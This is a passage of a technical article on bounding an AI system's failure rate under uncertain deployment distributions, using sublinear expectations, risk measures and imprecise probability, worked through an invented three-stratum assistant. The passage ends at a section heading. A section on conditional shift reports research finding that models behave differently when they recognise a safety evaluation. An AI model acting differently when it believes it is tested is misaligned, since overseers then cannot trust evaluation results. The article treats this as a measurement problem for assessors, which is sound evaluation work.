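# Bounding an AI system's failure rate when the distribution of deployment inputs is uncertain: sublinear expectations and the intervals they give

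## What an evaluation measures and what a deployment claim needs

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that it fails on an input drawn from a stated distribution. Developers estimate it before release by running the system on test inputs and counting the failures. But the decision to release the system concerns the inputs users will send later, and nobody knows their distribution exactly. One response is to specify the set of distributions that the assessor cannot rule out, work out the failure rate under each, and report the interval from the lowest rate to the highest. Probabilists call the highest rate an upper expectation. It is a sublinear expectation, which people in finance study as a coherent risk measure and researchers in imprecise probability study as an upper prevision. The interval's usefulness depends on how well the assessor can defend the set and whether the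 interval is narrow enough to inform the release decision.

### The average and its distribution

Let X be one input, and let F(X) equal 1 if the system fails on X and 0 if it does not. Under a distribution D of inputs, the failure rate is the expected value of this indicator:

$$R_D = E_D[F(X)]$$

Software engineers call a system's failure rate the probability of failure on demand. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a sum over possible demands, or inputs, of each demand's frequency multiplied by 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. A language model may answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next, in which case the failure rate is also an average over the model's randomness.

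If evaluators draw inputs independently from a test distribution P, the fraction of failures approaches R_P, the failure rate under P, as the test grows. A deployment claim needs R_Q, the failure rate under the deployment distribution Q, and drawing more inputs from P doesn't remove any difference between R_P and R_Q. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies this point to leaderboards. A score is an average over the mix of difficulties in the benchmark, so if that mix differs from the one of interest, the measured gap between two models is wrong, sometimes by enough to reverse their order.

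*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a construction in which the gap between R_P and R_Q can be arbitrarily close to 1. The system fails on exactly the inputs in a region A, which has almost no probability under P and almost all of it under Q. The test will nearly always find no failures, even though the deployed system will nearly always fail. A clean test therefore bounds R_P, but it doesn't bound R_Q without a further assumption that links the two distributions, such as that Q belongs to a stated set of possible deployment distributions.

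The mismatch also occurs in practice. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attackers' requests.

### Operational profiles

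No assessor can describe Q input by input. The usual simplification is to partition the inputs into strata, meaning classes such as routine questions or tasks with tools, and to give each stratum k a share q_k of the inputs in use. Those shares form the operational profile. The idea is an old one in software engineering: Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined the profile as the inputs a program receives together with their relative frequencies, and told testers to select test cases in proportion to it. If the system fails at rate r_k within stratum k, the overall rate is a weighted sum:

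$$R_Q = \sum_k q_k r_k$$

An invented assistant with three strata will serve as the running example. The figures describe no real system.

| Stratum | Test share | Failure rate | Contribution to the test average | Possible deployment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Medical and legal questions | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Tasks with tools | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

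The contributions add up to 0.00028, or 280 failures per million inputs. A benchmark built in these proportions would give roughly that rate, but hardly any user would experience it. The failure rate is 0.0001 for someone who sends only routine questions and 0.01, a hundred times as high, for someone who uses the assistant only for tasks with tools.

This is why Zhao calls reliability specific to users. It depends on the program and on what people do with it, so a rate given for a model without describing its use is incomplete. Users may also differ in what they require, which changes what counts as a failure. Zhao takes a real example from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another, so changing only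 the assumed mix of the two kinds of task substantially changed the model's inferred reliability. The mixes were hypothetical, since nobody had measured how often real users bring each kind of task.

### Who decides that the system failed

A failure rate also presupposes a procedure for deciding whether an output was a failure, which testers call the oracle. This procedure can be clear-cut. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) assessed a pipeline that extracts a chemical's hazard statements from a regulator's page, and counted an output as correct only if its set of hazard codes exactly matched the official record. For the invented assistant's medical questions, it is less clear whether a refusal to answer is a failure, or a correct answer with a misleading emphasis. Human raters disagree about such cases and overlook errors, and language models used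 as judges have their own biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A larger test does not correct these problems. If the oracle misses half of the failures on tool tasks, the recorded rate there will settle at 0.005 and appear more precise as the test grows, while the true rate stays at 0.01.

A failure rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card did not give the number of bad responses. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, and a reader cannot calculate it from the card.

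### Looking for faults and estimating a rate

Much of what AI developers call safety testing is meant to find inputs on which a system fails so that someone can repair it. Red teams do this by attacking the system, and it makes sense for them to concentrate on hard and suspicious cases. Zhao calls this debug testing and contrasts it with acceptance testing, in which testers treat the system as if it were already in use and ask whether the evidence supports a stated claim about the remaining risk. Musa and Ackerman made much the same distinction in 1989.

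The two kinds of testing can give very different impressions of the same system, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao gives the example of an older study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, a benefit to users ten times as large.

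So the number of failures a red team finds, or the share of its attacks that succeed, does not estimate R_Q. But if testers know how much more often they sampled each kind of input than users send it, they can reweight the results to match the operational profile. Musa and Ackerman did a crude version of this with a single factor. In their worked project, testing without redundant repetition stressed the software at twice the operational intensity, so they halved the measured rate. As Zhao states, reweighting cannot supply observations from regions the testers never sampled.

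### What a safety case claims

The failure rate matters because somebody wants to base a decision on it. Safety-critical industries often base such decisions on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that British regulators first adopted safety cases for nuclear installations in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. It quotes a UK defence standard that requires a justification "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". Q describes the inputs the system receives in that environment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers argue for the safety of autonomous vehicles and robots within a defined operating domain,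 and that the argument no longer covers a system once it leaves that domain.

Work on frontier AI has mostly considered what a model is capable of, in isolation from any particular deployment, as Habli and colleagues observe. The use of safety cases for frontier AI is also new. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an "aspirational north star". In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list open problems that include how to specify the top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far evaluation results generalise.

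For a failure rate, the claim is that R_Q is below some tolerable rate. In Zhao's example, a customer-support model is acceptable only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. A model with an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9% does not pass, even though the estimate is under the limit.

A low failure rate, with or without an interval around it, is only part of a case for safety. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a reliable system can still be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. Attackers choose their inputs in response to the defences, so those inputs need not follow any operational profile. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to resting a safety case on tests of the finished system. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their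 development, and that tests are one step in the safety case.

### Three uncertainties

Between a test result and a claim about R_Q stand three different kinds of ignorance, and they call for different remedies.

Sampling error comes from the finite size of the test, and more testing reduces it. Kaur calculates that if none of 520 prompts produces a harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57% at 95% confidence. In the invented assistant, sampling error affects the thin stratum most. A test of 10,000 inputs in the listed proportions contains about 100 tasks with tools, and if their true failure rate is 0.01, there is a 37% chance that none of them fails.

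Even an infinite test would leave the deployment distribution uncertain. Reducing that uncertainty requires evidence about use, such as logs. Tunctürk and colleagues show how an assessor can tell whether evidence about use or evidence about the models is scarcer. They sorted chemicals into those with one hazard statement and those with several, and first set the share with one statement at 0.20. For a version of the pipeline in which three models vote, the interval for the failure rate was then 0.0264 wide. Letting the share range from 0.05 to 0.35 widened it to 0.0382. Limited knowledge of the models therefore accounted for more of the width than uncertainty about the share did. These figures understate the difference, because the tests covered nine chemicals and the interval leaves out sampling error.

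Conditional shift is a change in how the system behaves on the same recorded input. Write r'_k for the failure rate in stratum k during deployment. With p_k for the test shares, the difference between the two overall rates splits exactly in two:

$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\, r_k + \sum_k q_k\, (r'_k - r_k)$$

Ranges for the shares address only the first sum. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) points out that the common assumption of "covariate shift" sets the second to zero. Either sum could matter, and a drop in performance alone does not show which one caused it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites language models that reached 95% in evaluation and 34% in deployment. Such a gap could come from different questions, from different behaviour on similar questions, or from both. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong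 and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a way to divide such a loss between these causes, using the example of an employment predictor trained in West Virginia whose accuracy fell from 70% to 61% in Maryland.

For AI agents, an unusual source of the second sum is that a model may recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models in safety evaluations and in production situations that tested a comparable distinction. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the evaluation moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The evaluation and production situations were not identical, so some of the gap may come from the inputs. The gap was reassuring here because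 the models did better in production, but nobody should rely on it running in that direction.

Which differences count toward the second sum depends partly on what the assessor records. If users set harder tool tasks than the testers did, and the assessor records only "task with tools", a change in the inputs will look like a change in the system's behaviour.

### The interval for the invented assistant

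Now hold the three failure rates fixed, as if the test had been unlimited and behaviour did not change in use, and let only the shares vary within the ranges in the table. Let m be the share of medical and legal questions and t the share of tasks with tools. Routine questions make up the remaining 1 − m − t, so the overall rate is

$$R_Q = 0.0001 + 0.0009\,m + 0.0099\,t$$

Moving a given share of inputs from routine questions to tool tasks raises the failure rate eleven times as much as moving it to medical and legal questions. The rate is therefore highest when t is at its upper limit of 0.15. Routine questions must make up at least 0.70, which leaves 0.15 for m, below its own limit of 0.20. The shares (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) give a rate of 0.00007 + 0.00015 + 0.0015 = 0.00172. The rate is lowest when m and t are at their minima of 0.04 and 0.01. This leaves 0.95 for routine questions and gives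 a rate of 0.000235.

The test average of 0.00028 is close to the bottom of this interval because, as the table shows, the test contained tool tasks at the smallest share anyone considers possible in deployment. The top of the interval is about six times the test average, and tool tasks contribute 87% of that upper value. If conditional shift also doubled the failure rate on tool tasks to 0.02, the upper value would rise to 0.00322, well above the original interval.

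Suppose the safety case sets the tolerable rate at 0.002. The upper end of the interval is below that, so the claim holds for every profile within the ranges. If the tolerable rate is 0.0002, even the lower end exceeds it, so the claim fails for every profile and the developer has to improve the system. A tolerable rate of 0.001 falls inside the interval, so whether the claim holds depends on how people will use the assistant. The formula shows that the rate stays below 0.001 as long as tool tasks make up less than 7% of inputs, wherever the medical and legal share falls in its range. A few weeks of usage logs might establish that tool tasks stay below 7%, or the developer could enforce this by limiting access to the tools.

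## Upper and lower expectations: definitions, the set behind them, and their reading as prices

The method that gave the invented assistant's interval works for any quantity that depends on the input, such as dollars lost or minutes of a doctor's time spent correcting an answer. Write Y for such a quantity and 𝒬 for the ambiguity set, the set of deployment distributions that the assessor does not rule out. The upper and lower expectations of Y are

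$$\overline{E}[Y] = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[Y], \qquad \underline{E}[Y] = \inf_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[Y]$$

where sup and inf mean the largest and smallest values, or the limits of these when no single distribution attains them. With F as the failure indicator, the assistant has an upper expectation of 0.00172 and a lower one of 0.000235.

### The four axioms

The mathematician Shige Peng, who wanted to describe financial markets whose means and volatilities are uncertain, started from the properties of the functional and not from a set. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Sublinear expectation structure under finite states space*, restate Peng's definition. A sublinear expectation assigns a number to every quantity so that, for all Y and Z, every constant c and every λ ≥ 0:

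- Monotonicity: if Y ≤ Z on every input, then Ē[Y] ≤ Ē[Z].
- Constant preservation: Ē[c] = c.
- Subadditivity: Ē[Y + Z] ≤ Ē[Y] + Ē[Z].
- Positive homogeneity: Ē[λY] = λĒ[Y].

For a failure rate, monotonicity means that a repair that removes failures without introducing any cannot raise the upper rate, and that a stricter oracle cannot lower it. Constant preservation means that a system that fails on every input has an upper rate of 1, whatever the assessor believes about deployment. Subadditivity lets a developer bound two kinds of failure separately and add the bounds. Positive homogeneity lets the developer change units, from failures per task to failures per million tasks, or to dollars if every failure costs the same.

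Adding a known cost c to an uncertain cost Y raises the upper expectation by exactly c. Subadditivity and the rule that Ē[c] = c for any constant c give Ē[Y + c] ≤ Ē[Y] + c. Applying them to Y = (Y + c) − c gives the opposite inequality, so the two sides are equal. For example, if each task costs five cents to run, including that cost raises the upper expectation of the total cost per task by five cents.

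An ordinary expectation satisfies all four axioms, with equality in subadditivity. The largest expectation over any set of distributions also satisfies all four. Subadditivity holds because, under each Q in the set, the expectation of Y + Z is E_Q[Y] + E_Q[Z], which is at most Ē[Y] + Ē[Z], so the largest such value is also at most Ē[Y] + Ē[Z].

### From the axioms back to a set

Conversely, every functional that satisfies the axioms is the largest ordinary expectation over some set of distributions. So an assessor who proposes a cautious bound and accepts the axioms has chosen an ambiguity set, perhaps without noticing, and critics can ask which distributions are in it.

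When there are a finite number n of possible inputs, the proof needs only elementary geometry. A quantity Y is a list of n numbers, a distribution q is a list of n probabilities, and the expectation is the dot product q·Y. Let M be the set of all distributions q for which q·Y ≤ Ē[Y] for every Y. No q in M can give an expectation above Ē, so we only need to show that for any quantity Y₀, some q in M satisfies q·Y₀ = Ē[Y₀]. We can assume that Ē[Y₀] = 0, subtracting a constant from Y₀ if necessary.

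Now let A be the set of quantities whose upper expectation is negative. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity make A a convex cone, meaning that it contains the sum of any two of its members and every positive multiple of each. It is also open, and Y₀ lies outside it. By the separating hyperplane theorem there is a nonzero list q with

$$q \cdot Y \le q \cdot Y_0 \quad \text{for all } Y \text{ in } A$$

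Because A contains arbitrarily large and arbitrarily small multiples of its members, this is possible only if q·Y ≤ 0 for every Y in A and q·Y₀ ≥ 0. Y₀ − ε belongs to A for every ε > 0, so letting ε shrink to 0 gives q·Y₀ ≤ 0, and hence q·Y₀ = 0. Every quantity that is negative on all inputs also belongs to A, by monotonicity and constant preservation. If q had a negative entry, its product with one of these quantities would be positive, so q has no negative entries, and dividing it by its total makes it a distribution. For any Y and every ε > 0, Y − Ē[Y] − ε belongs to A, so letting ε shrink again gives q·Y ≤ Ē[Y]. So q is in M and reaches the upper expectation of Y₀.

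M is the only closed convex set that produces Ē. Adding mixtures of profiles already in an ambiguity set leaves every upper expectation unchanged, so for the assistant we only need to check the five corners of the region that the share ranges define.

| Shares: routine, medical and legal, tools | Failures on tool tasks (A) | Failures on medical and legal questions (B) | A + B | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
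| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00004 | 0.00014 | 0.000235 |
| 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00020 | 0.00030 | 0.000379 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.00100 | 0.00020 | 0.00120 | 0.001270 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.00150 | 0.00015 | 0.00165 | 0.001720 |
| 0.81, 0.04, 0.15 | 0.00150 | 0.00004 | 0.00154 | 0.001621 |

Prompts can be of any length, so the space of inputs is better thought of as infinite. Yang and Zhang prove that on finitely many states, if a sequence of quantities decreases to a limit, their upper expectations decrease to the upper expectation of the limit, but they note that this can fail in general. For example, define a quantity that equals 1 when the system fails on a prompt longer than m words, and 0 otherwise. As m grows, this quantity falls to 0 for every prompt. But if the system fails on all very long prompts, and for every length the ambiguity set contains a distribution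 concentrated on prompts of that length, the upper expectation stays at 1 for every m. Sorting inputs into a few strata avoids the problem but ignores differences within each stratum.

### The lower end

There is no need for a separate theory of lower expectations. The smallest value of E_Q[Y] is minus the largest value of E_Q[−Y], so

$$\underline{E}[Y] = -\overline{E}[-Y]$$

For a failure indicator, this means the lowest failure rate is 1 minus the highest success rate. The assistant's highest success rate is 0.999765, so its lowest failure rate is 0.000235. Its highest failure and success rates add up to more than 1 (1.001485) because different profiles produce them. The excess over 1 equals the width of the interval.

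### Adding hazards

Safety engineers usually divide a risk into hazards and give each to a different team. Suppose one team bounds hazard A, the assistant's failures on tool tasks, and another bounds hazard B, its failures on medical and legal questions. The upper rates in the table are 0.0015 for A and 0.0002 for B, which add up to 0.0017. The upper rate of A and B together is lower, at 0.00165, because no single profile produces both maxima.

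Adding separate bounds is thus safe but loose. The excess is small here. If failures on routine questions count as another hazard, with an upper rate of 0.000095, the three bounds add up to 0.001795, while the true upper rate is 0.00172. With a tolerable rate of 0.00175, the system would meet the limit but the sum would exceed it. The excess can be much larger. If there are ten strata, each with a failure rate of 0.001, and the assessor knows nothing about the profile, any stratum might make up all the traffic. Failures in each stratum then have an upper rate of 0.001, and the sum is 0.01, although every possible profile gives an overall rate of 0.001. With n hazards, the sum can be up to n times the true upper rate. Teams that share one ambiguity set can avoid this by reporting rates for each profile and adding them before taking the maximum.

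With some other cautious-looking risk measures, the values for separate losses can add up to less than the value for the total loss. One example is value-at-risk, a quantile of the loss distribution that banks have long used. Suppose hazards A and B each cause a loss with probability 0.9%, never both at once. The 99th percentile of each loss is zero, so the two percentiles sum to zero. But a loss occurs 1.8% of the time, so the 99th percentile of the total loss is positive. *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2001) proves that value-at-risk can also fail a weaker consistency requirement on prices, called avoiding sure loss.

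### Three traditions and their signs

Peng's sublinear expectations belong to probability theory, but the same functional also arose in finance, from the question of how much capital a regulator should require against a risky position. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four desirable properties for a measure of risk, called measures with those properties coherent, and compared them with the methods that exchanges and US regulators were using. They also showed that every coherent measure can be constructed by taking the worst case over a set of scenarios, which is the representation theorem in financial terms.

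Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* starts from betting. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had identified a person's probability for an event with the single rate at which that person would bet on either side. Walley allowed two rates, one for each side, and called the resulting prices for general quantities lower and upper previsions. His axioms look different. On a linear space, an upper prevision Ē must be subadditive and positively homogeneous, and Ē[Y] must not exceed the largest possible value of Y. These axioms imply monotonicity. If Y ≤ Z, then subadditivity gives Ē[Y] ≤ Ē[Y − Z] + Ē[Z], and Ē[Y − Z] is at most the largest value of Y − Z, which is not positive.

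Pelessoni and Vicig proved in 2001 that the financial axioms and Walley's define the same functionals. Researchers in the two fields had already begun to notice each other's work, and Delbaen (2002), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, cites Walley's book. But Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, write that the connection has received little attention, and they use it to bring both theories into machine learning.

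Sign conventions differ between these literatures. Artzner and colleagues apply their risk measure ρ to the value of a position to its holder, so ρ decreases as that value increases, whereas Ē increases with its argument. Pelessoni and Vicig give the translation ρ(Y) = Ē[−Y/r], where r is what one dollar invested today will be worth when the position pays out. For a task that finishes in seconds, r is 1. The correspondence is as follows, where L is the loss on one task at 1,000 dollars per failure.

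| Tradition | Name of the functional | What it applies to | Upper value, $1.72 | Lower value, $0.235 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (Peng) | Sublinear expectation | Any quantity | Ē[L] | −Ē[−L] |
| Finance (Artzner and colleagues) | Coherent risk measure ρ | Value to the holder | ρ(−L) | −ρ(L) |
| Imprecise probability (Walley) | Upper and lower prevision | Payoff of a gamble | Upper prevision of L | Lower prevision of L |

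Fröhlich and Williamson treat positive numbers as losses throughout, which avoids the minus signs and makes a coherent risk measure the same as a sublinear expectation.

### The two values as prices

Suppose a claim pays its holder $1,000 if the assistant fails on one task and nothing otherwise. Its expected payout lies between $0.235 and $1.72, depending on the profile. An agent who trusts only the ambiguity set will accept a trade if the trade's expected gain is zero or positive under every distribution in the set. Fröhlich and Williamson describe this as a committee in which each member holds a precise belief and trades require a unanimous vote.

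Such an agent will pay at most $0.235 for the claim, because at any higher price it would lose money on average under some profile. It will sell the claim, which amounts to insuring the task, for no less than $1.72. Between these prices it neither buys nor sells. Walley interpreted the lower prevision as the highest acceptable buying price and the upper prevision as the lowest acceptable selling price. An insurer who relied on the test average would charge $0.28 and, under the worst profile, lose $1.44 per task on average.

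By positive homogeneity, the premium for a million tasks is a million times $1.72. This assumes that the second million dollars of loss is no worse for the agent than the first. A company that could absorb a few failures but would go bankrupt after many might reasonably ask for more per task as its exposure grows. In *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, Pelessoni and Vicig work out which parts of the theory still hold when prices may rise faster than the stake. The upper price becomes the maximum, over distributions Q, of E_Q[Y] minus a penalty that depends on Q, so an implausible distribution affects the price only when the stakes are high.

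Suppose the agent keeps the present set without penalty and adds one far-fetched profile, consisting only of tool tasks, with a penalty of $9. At $1,000 per failure, that profile gives 10 − 9 = $1, which is less than the original set's $1.72, so the premium doesn't change. At $10,000 per failure, it gives 100 − 9 = $91, while the original set gives $17.20, so the premium becomes $91. A tenfold rise in the cost of a failure has raised the premium more than fiftyfold. Whether a developer should want this depends on what the bound is for. If it is for a failure rate, which has no stakes attached, positive homogeneity is hard to object to.

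### Sure loss and coherence

Treating an assessor's numbers as prices is a practical way to check them. Suppose three departments supply upper limits for the shares of the assistant's tasks: at most 80% routine questions, at most 10% medical and legal questions, and at most 5% tasks with tools. Together these limits guarantee a loss for an agent who sells tickets at those prices, even though each figure may look sensible alone. If the agent sells one ticket for each stratum, and each ticket pays 1,000 dollars if the next task falls in its stratum, the agent takes in 800 + 100 + 50 = 950 dollars and pays out 1,000 whichever stratum comes up.

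Walley's condition of avoiding sure loss excludes this. For any quantities Y₁, …, Yₙ and any non-negative stakes s₁, …, sₙ, the agent's combined gain from selling at the stated prices must not be negative everywhere:

$$\sup \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \left(\overline{E}[Y_i] - Y_i\right) \ge 0$$

A set of upper prices avoids sure loss exactly when at least one distribution is consistent with all of them. The departments' upper limits of 80%, 10% and 5% add up to 95%, but the shares in a profile must add up to 100%, so the departments' ambiguity set is empty.

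Coherence is stricter and also rules out limits that are merely looser than the other limits imply. The ranges for the assistant allow routine questions to reach 95%. Suppose the assessor had written 98%, leaving the minimums at 4% for medical and legal questions and 1% for tool tasks. Some profiles would still fit the ranges, so nobody could force a sure loss. But the agent would ask 980 dollars for a ticket on a routine question while being willing to pay 40 dollars and 10 dollars for tickets on the other two strata. Buying those two tickets costs 50 dollars and brings in 1,000 dollars unless the question is routine, so the agent gains 950 dollars if the question is not routine and loses 50 dollars if it is. Selling the routine ticket for 950 dollars gives the same result, so the agent already accepts, in effect, a price 30 dollars lower than the one it asks.

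Formally, coherence requires that the sum above, after subtracting the gain from one further sale, s₀(Ē[Y₀] − Y₀), be non-negative in at least one case. Here the result is −30 dollars in every case. Walley's correction, the natural extension, takes the largest expectation over the distributions that satisfy all the stated limits. It replaces 98% with 95%, and as Fröhlich and Williamson explain, it lowers the stated prices only as far as coherence requires. The original ranges need no correction, because each of their limits is attained at one or more of the five corners.

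### Superhedging

The $1.72 premium can also be derived without searching over profiles, as a superhedging price, which is the price of the cheapest portfolio that covers a liability in every state of the world. Suppose the agent can buy tickets on tool tasks for 15 cents per dollar of payout and sell tickets on routine questions for 70 cents per dollar. These prices are the limits of the two ranges. The average loss is $0.10 on a routine question, $1 on a medical or legal question and $10 on a task with tools.

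The agent keeps $1 in cash, spends $1.35 on tickets that pay $9 on a tool task, and receives $0.63 for selling tickets that pay $0.90 on a routine question. This portfolio costs 1 + 1.35 − 0.63 = 1.72 dollars. It is worth $0.10 on a routine question, $10 on a tool task and $1 in the remaining stratum, which exactly covers the agent's loss in each case. No cheaper portfolio can cover the loss at these prices, because under the profile (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) the tickets are fairly priced and the loss averages $1.72.

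By linear programming duality, the average loss under the worst profile equals the price of the cheapest hedge, and a reviewer can verify the bound with a short calculation. For any profile, the average loss is 1 + 9t − 0.9r dollars, where t is the share of tool tasks and r is the share of routine questions. Since t is at most 0.15 and r is at least 0.70, the average loss cannot exceed $1.72. The hedge covers only uncertainty about the profile. An individual tool task still costs either nothing or $1,000, and the insurer relies on having many tasks to average out that variation.

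### Upper probabilities

The upper expectation of an event's indicator is the event's upper probability. The limits on the assistant's shares are upper probabilities. For example, 0.15 is the upper probability that the next input is a task with tools. Fröhlich and Williamson stress that upper probabilities do not in general determine upper expectations, whereas in ordinary probability theory the probabilities of events determine every expectation.

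Suppose we drop two corners from the assistant's table and keep only the profiles (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.81, 0.04, 0.15), with their mixtures. Each stratum's share still has the same range, and so does the combined share of any two strata. But the upper failure rate falls from 0.00172 to 0.001621, because the smaller set excludes the profile with 15% tool tasks and 15% medical and legal questions. Usage logs might support this exclusion if users who bring tool tasks rarely ask about medicine or law. An assessor who records only a range for each stratum loses that information and has to use the largest set that fits the ranges.

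### Law invariance

Many risk measures in finance are law-invariant, meaning that they give the same value to any two quantities with the same distribution under a reference distribution, which here is the test distribution P. The worst-subpopulation rate is the highest average failure rate over any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of P. It is law-invariant too, but the upper failure rate over a set of operational profiles usually isn't.

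Two other systems could have the same test average as the assistant, 0.00028, with one failing only on routine questions, at a rate of about 0.00031, and the other only on tool tasks, at a rate of 0.028. With the same share ranges, the upper rate would be about 0.0003 for the first system, 0.0042 for the second and 0.00172 for the assistant. A law-invariant measure would assign all three systems the same number, because the test average fully determines a failure indicator's distribution under P.

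The density ratio is how many times as frequent an input is in deployment as in testing. Fröhlich and Williamson explain that if the set behind a law-invariant measure contains a density ratio, it also contains every rearrangement of that ratio that has the same distribution under P. The assistant's ranges let tool tasks, which make up 1% of the test, become fifteen times as frequent. Law invariance would then require the assessor to let any other 1% of test inputs become fifteen times as frequent, including a 1% that contains every failure. The upper rate would therefore be 15 × 0.00028 = 0.0042 for all three systems.

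Whether to accept law invariance depends on the available evidence. A law-invariant bound needs no strata, which helps when nobody can say in advance which inputs will become common, and it protects against a shift toward failures the assessor had not thought to classify. But it leaves out what the assessor knows about how the system will be used, and it depends on a single trusted reference distribution. Walley's framework has no such distribution, so law invariance cannot be defined in it. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2023) take a middle course, in which a measure evaluates a loss together with a set of plausible probabilities. Law invariance can then take several natural forms, and they prove that a few of these are equivalent.

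### Confidence limits and averages over profiles

If the deployment profile lies within the ranges and behaviour doesn't change, the failure rate cannot exceed 0.00172, but there is no guarantee for profiles outside the ranges. This bound is different from a 95% confidence limit, which is computed from a sample by a procedure that covers the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples, and which normally approaches the true value as the sample grows. The interval for the assistant was calculated from failure rates assumed to be known exactly, so it has no confidence level and further testing would not change it.

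*Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (Salač, Kupper and Sutter, 2025) considers data from several sources whose distributions differ slightly, and a decision that will apply under yet another distribution from the same neighbourhood. Some uncertainty then remains even with infinite data. The ambiguity set for deployment fits this case. It can be confused with the sets of distributions that statisticians draw around a finite sample to guard against sampling error, which should shrink as the sample grows. Fröhlich and Williamson call this second kind of ambiguity "hallucinated ambiguity". An assessor who reports a set should say which purpose it serves.

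Another way to handle an unknown profile is to put a probability distribution on the profiles themselves, called a second-order distribution, and average the failure rate over it, which gives a single number. If an assessor gives each of the five corners in the table a probability of one fifth, the average failure rate is 0.001045. This is also the rate under the average profile of 79% routine questions, 12.6% medical and legal questions and 8.4% tool tasks. The second-order distribution affects the price of insuring one task only through that average profile, and the agent would buy and sell the claim at the same price, just under $1.05. The upper expectation is the largest average that any second-order distribution on the set can give, so it doesn't depend on choosing one.

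The choice matters because equal weights express a definite belief about use, not an absence of belief. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, which Fröhlich and Williamson recount, illustrates this. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the urn with known contents, whichever colour they bet on. But anyone who averaged symmetrically over the possible contents would assign probability one half to each colour in both urns and be indifferent. With a set containing every possible composition, the lower price of a 100-dollar bet on red is 50 dollars for the known urn and zero for the unknown one, so the preference makes sense. The drawback of a set that excludes nothing is that it justifies declining every bet on the unknown urn, even at a price of one dollar.

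## Choosing the set of possible deployment distributions

An assessor who excludes no distribution gets an interval from 0 to 1 for any system that fails on some inputs and handles others correctly. To get a useful interval, the assessor must exclude some distributions and justify excluding them. Most standard methods for this come from distributionally robust optimisation, the study of decisions that do well under the worst distribution in a set. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) works with three standard families: sets that limit moments such as the mean and covariance, sets that limit a divergence from a reference distribution, and sets that limit the Wasserstein distance from a reference distribution, which depends on how much probability must move between inputs and how far. Here the reference is the test distribution P. The system's failure rate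 under P is p, and we assume for now that the assessor knows it exactly.

### Ranges for the stratum shares

If the failure rates r_k are fixed and each share q_k must lie between limits l_k and u_k, the upper failure rate is the solution of a linear programme:

$$\max_q \sum_k q_k r_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad l_k \le q_k \le u_k, \quad \sum_k q_k = 1$$

This problem is easy to solve by hand. We give every stratum its minimum share, then assign the remainder to the stratum with the highest failure rate until it reaches its maximum, then to the next highest, and so on until nothing remains. For the invented assistant, this gives the same profile as before, (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), and an upper rate of 0.00172. Starting with the lowest failure rate instead gives the lower end of the interval.

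The interval is narrow because the assessor assumes both that each stratum's share of deployment inputs stays within its range and that the inputs within each stratum have the same distribution in deployment as in testing. Without the second assumption, deployment could consist entirely of failing inputs, in permitted proportions, and the upper failure rate would be 1. An assessor can defend the ranges with usage logs, records from a similar product, or a control such as a quota on tool use. The second assumption is harder to defend. Finer strata make it more plausible but leave fewer test inputs in each.

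### Total variation and contamination

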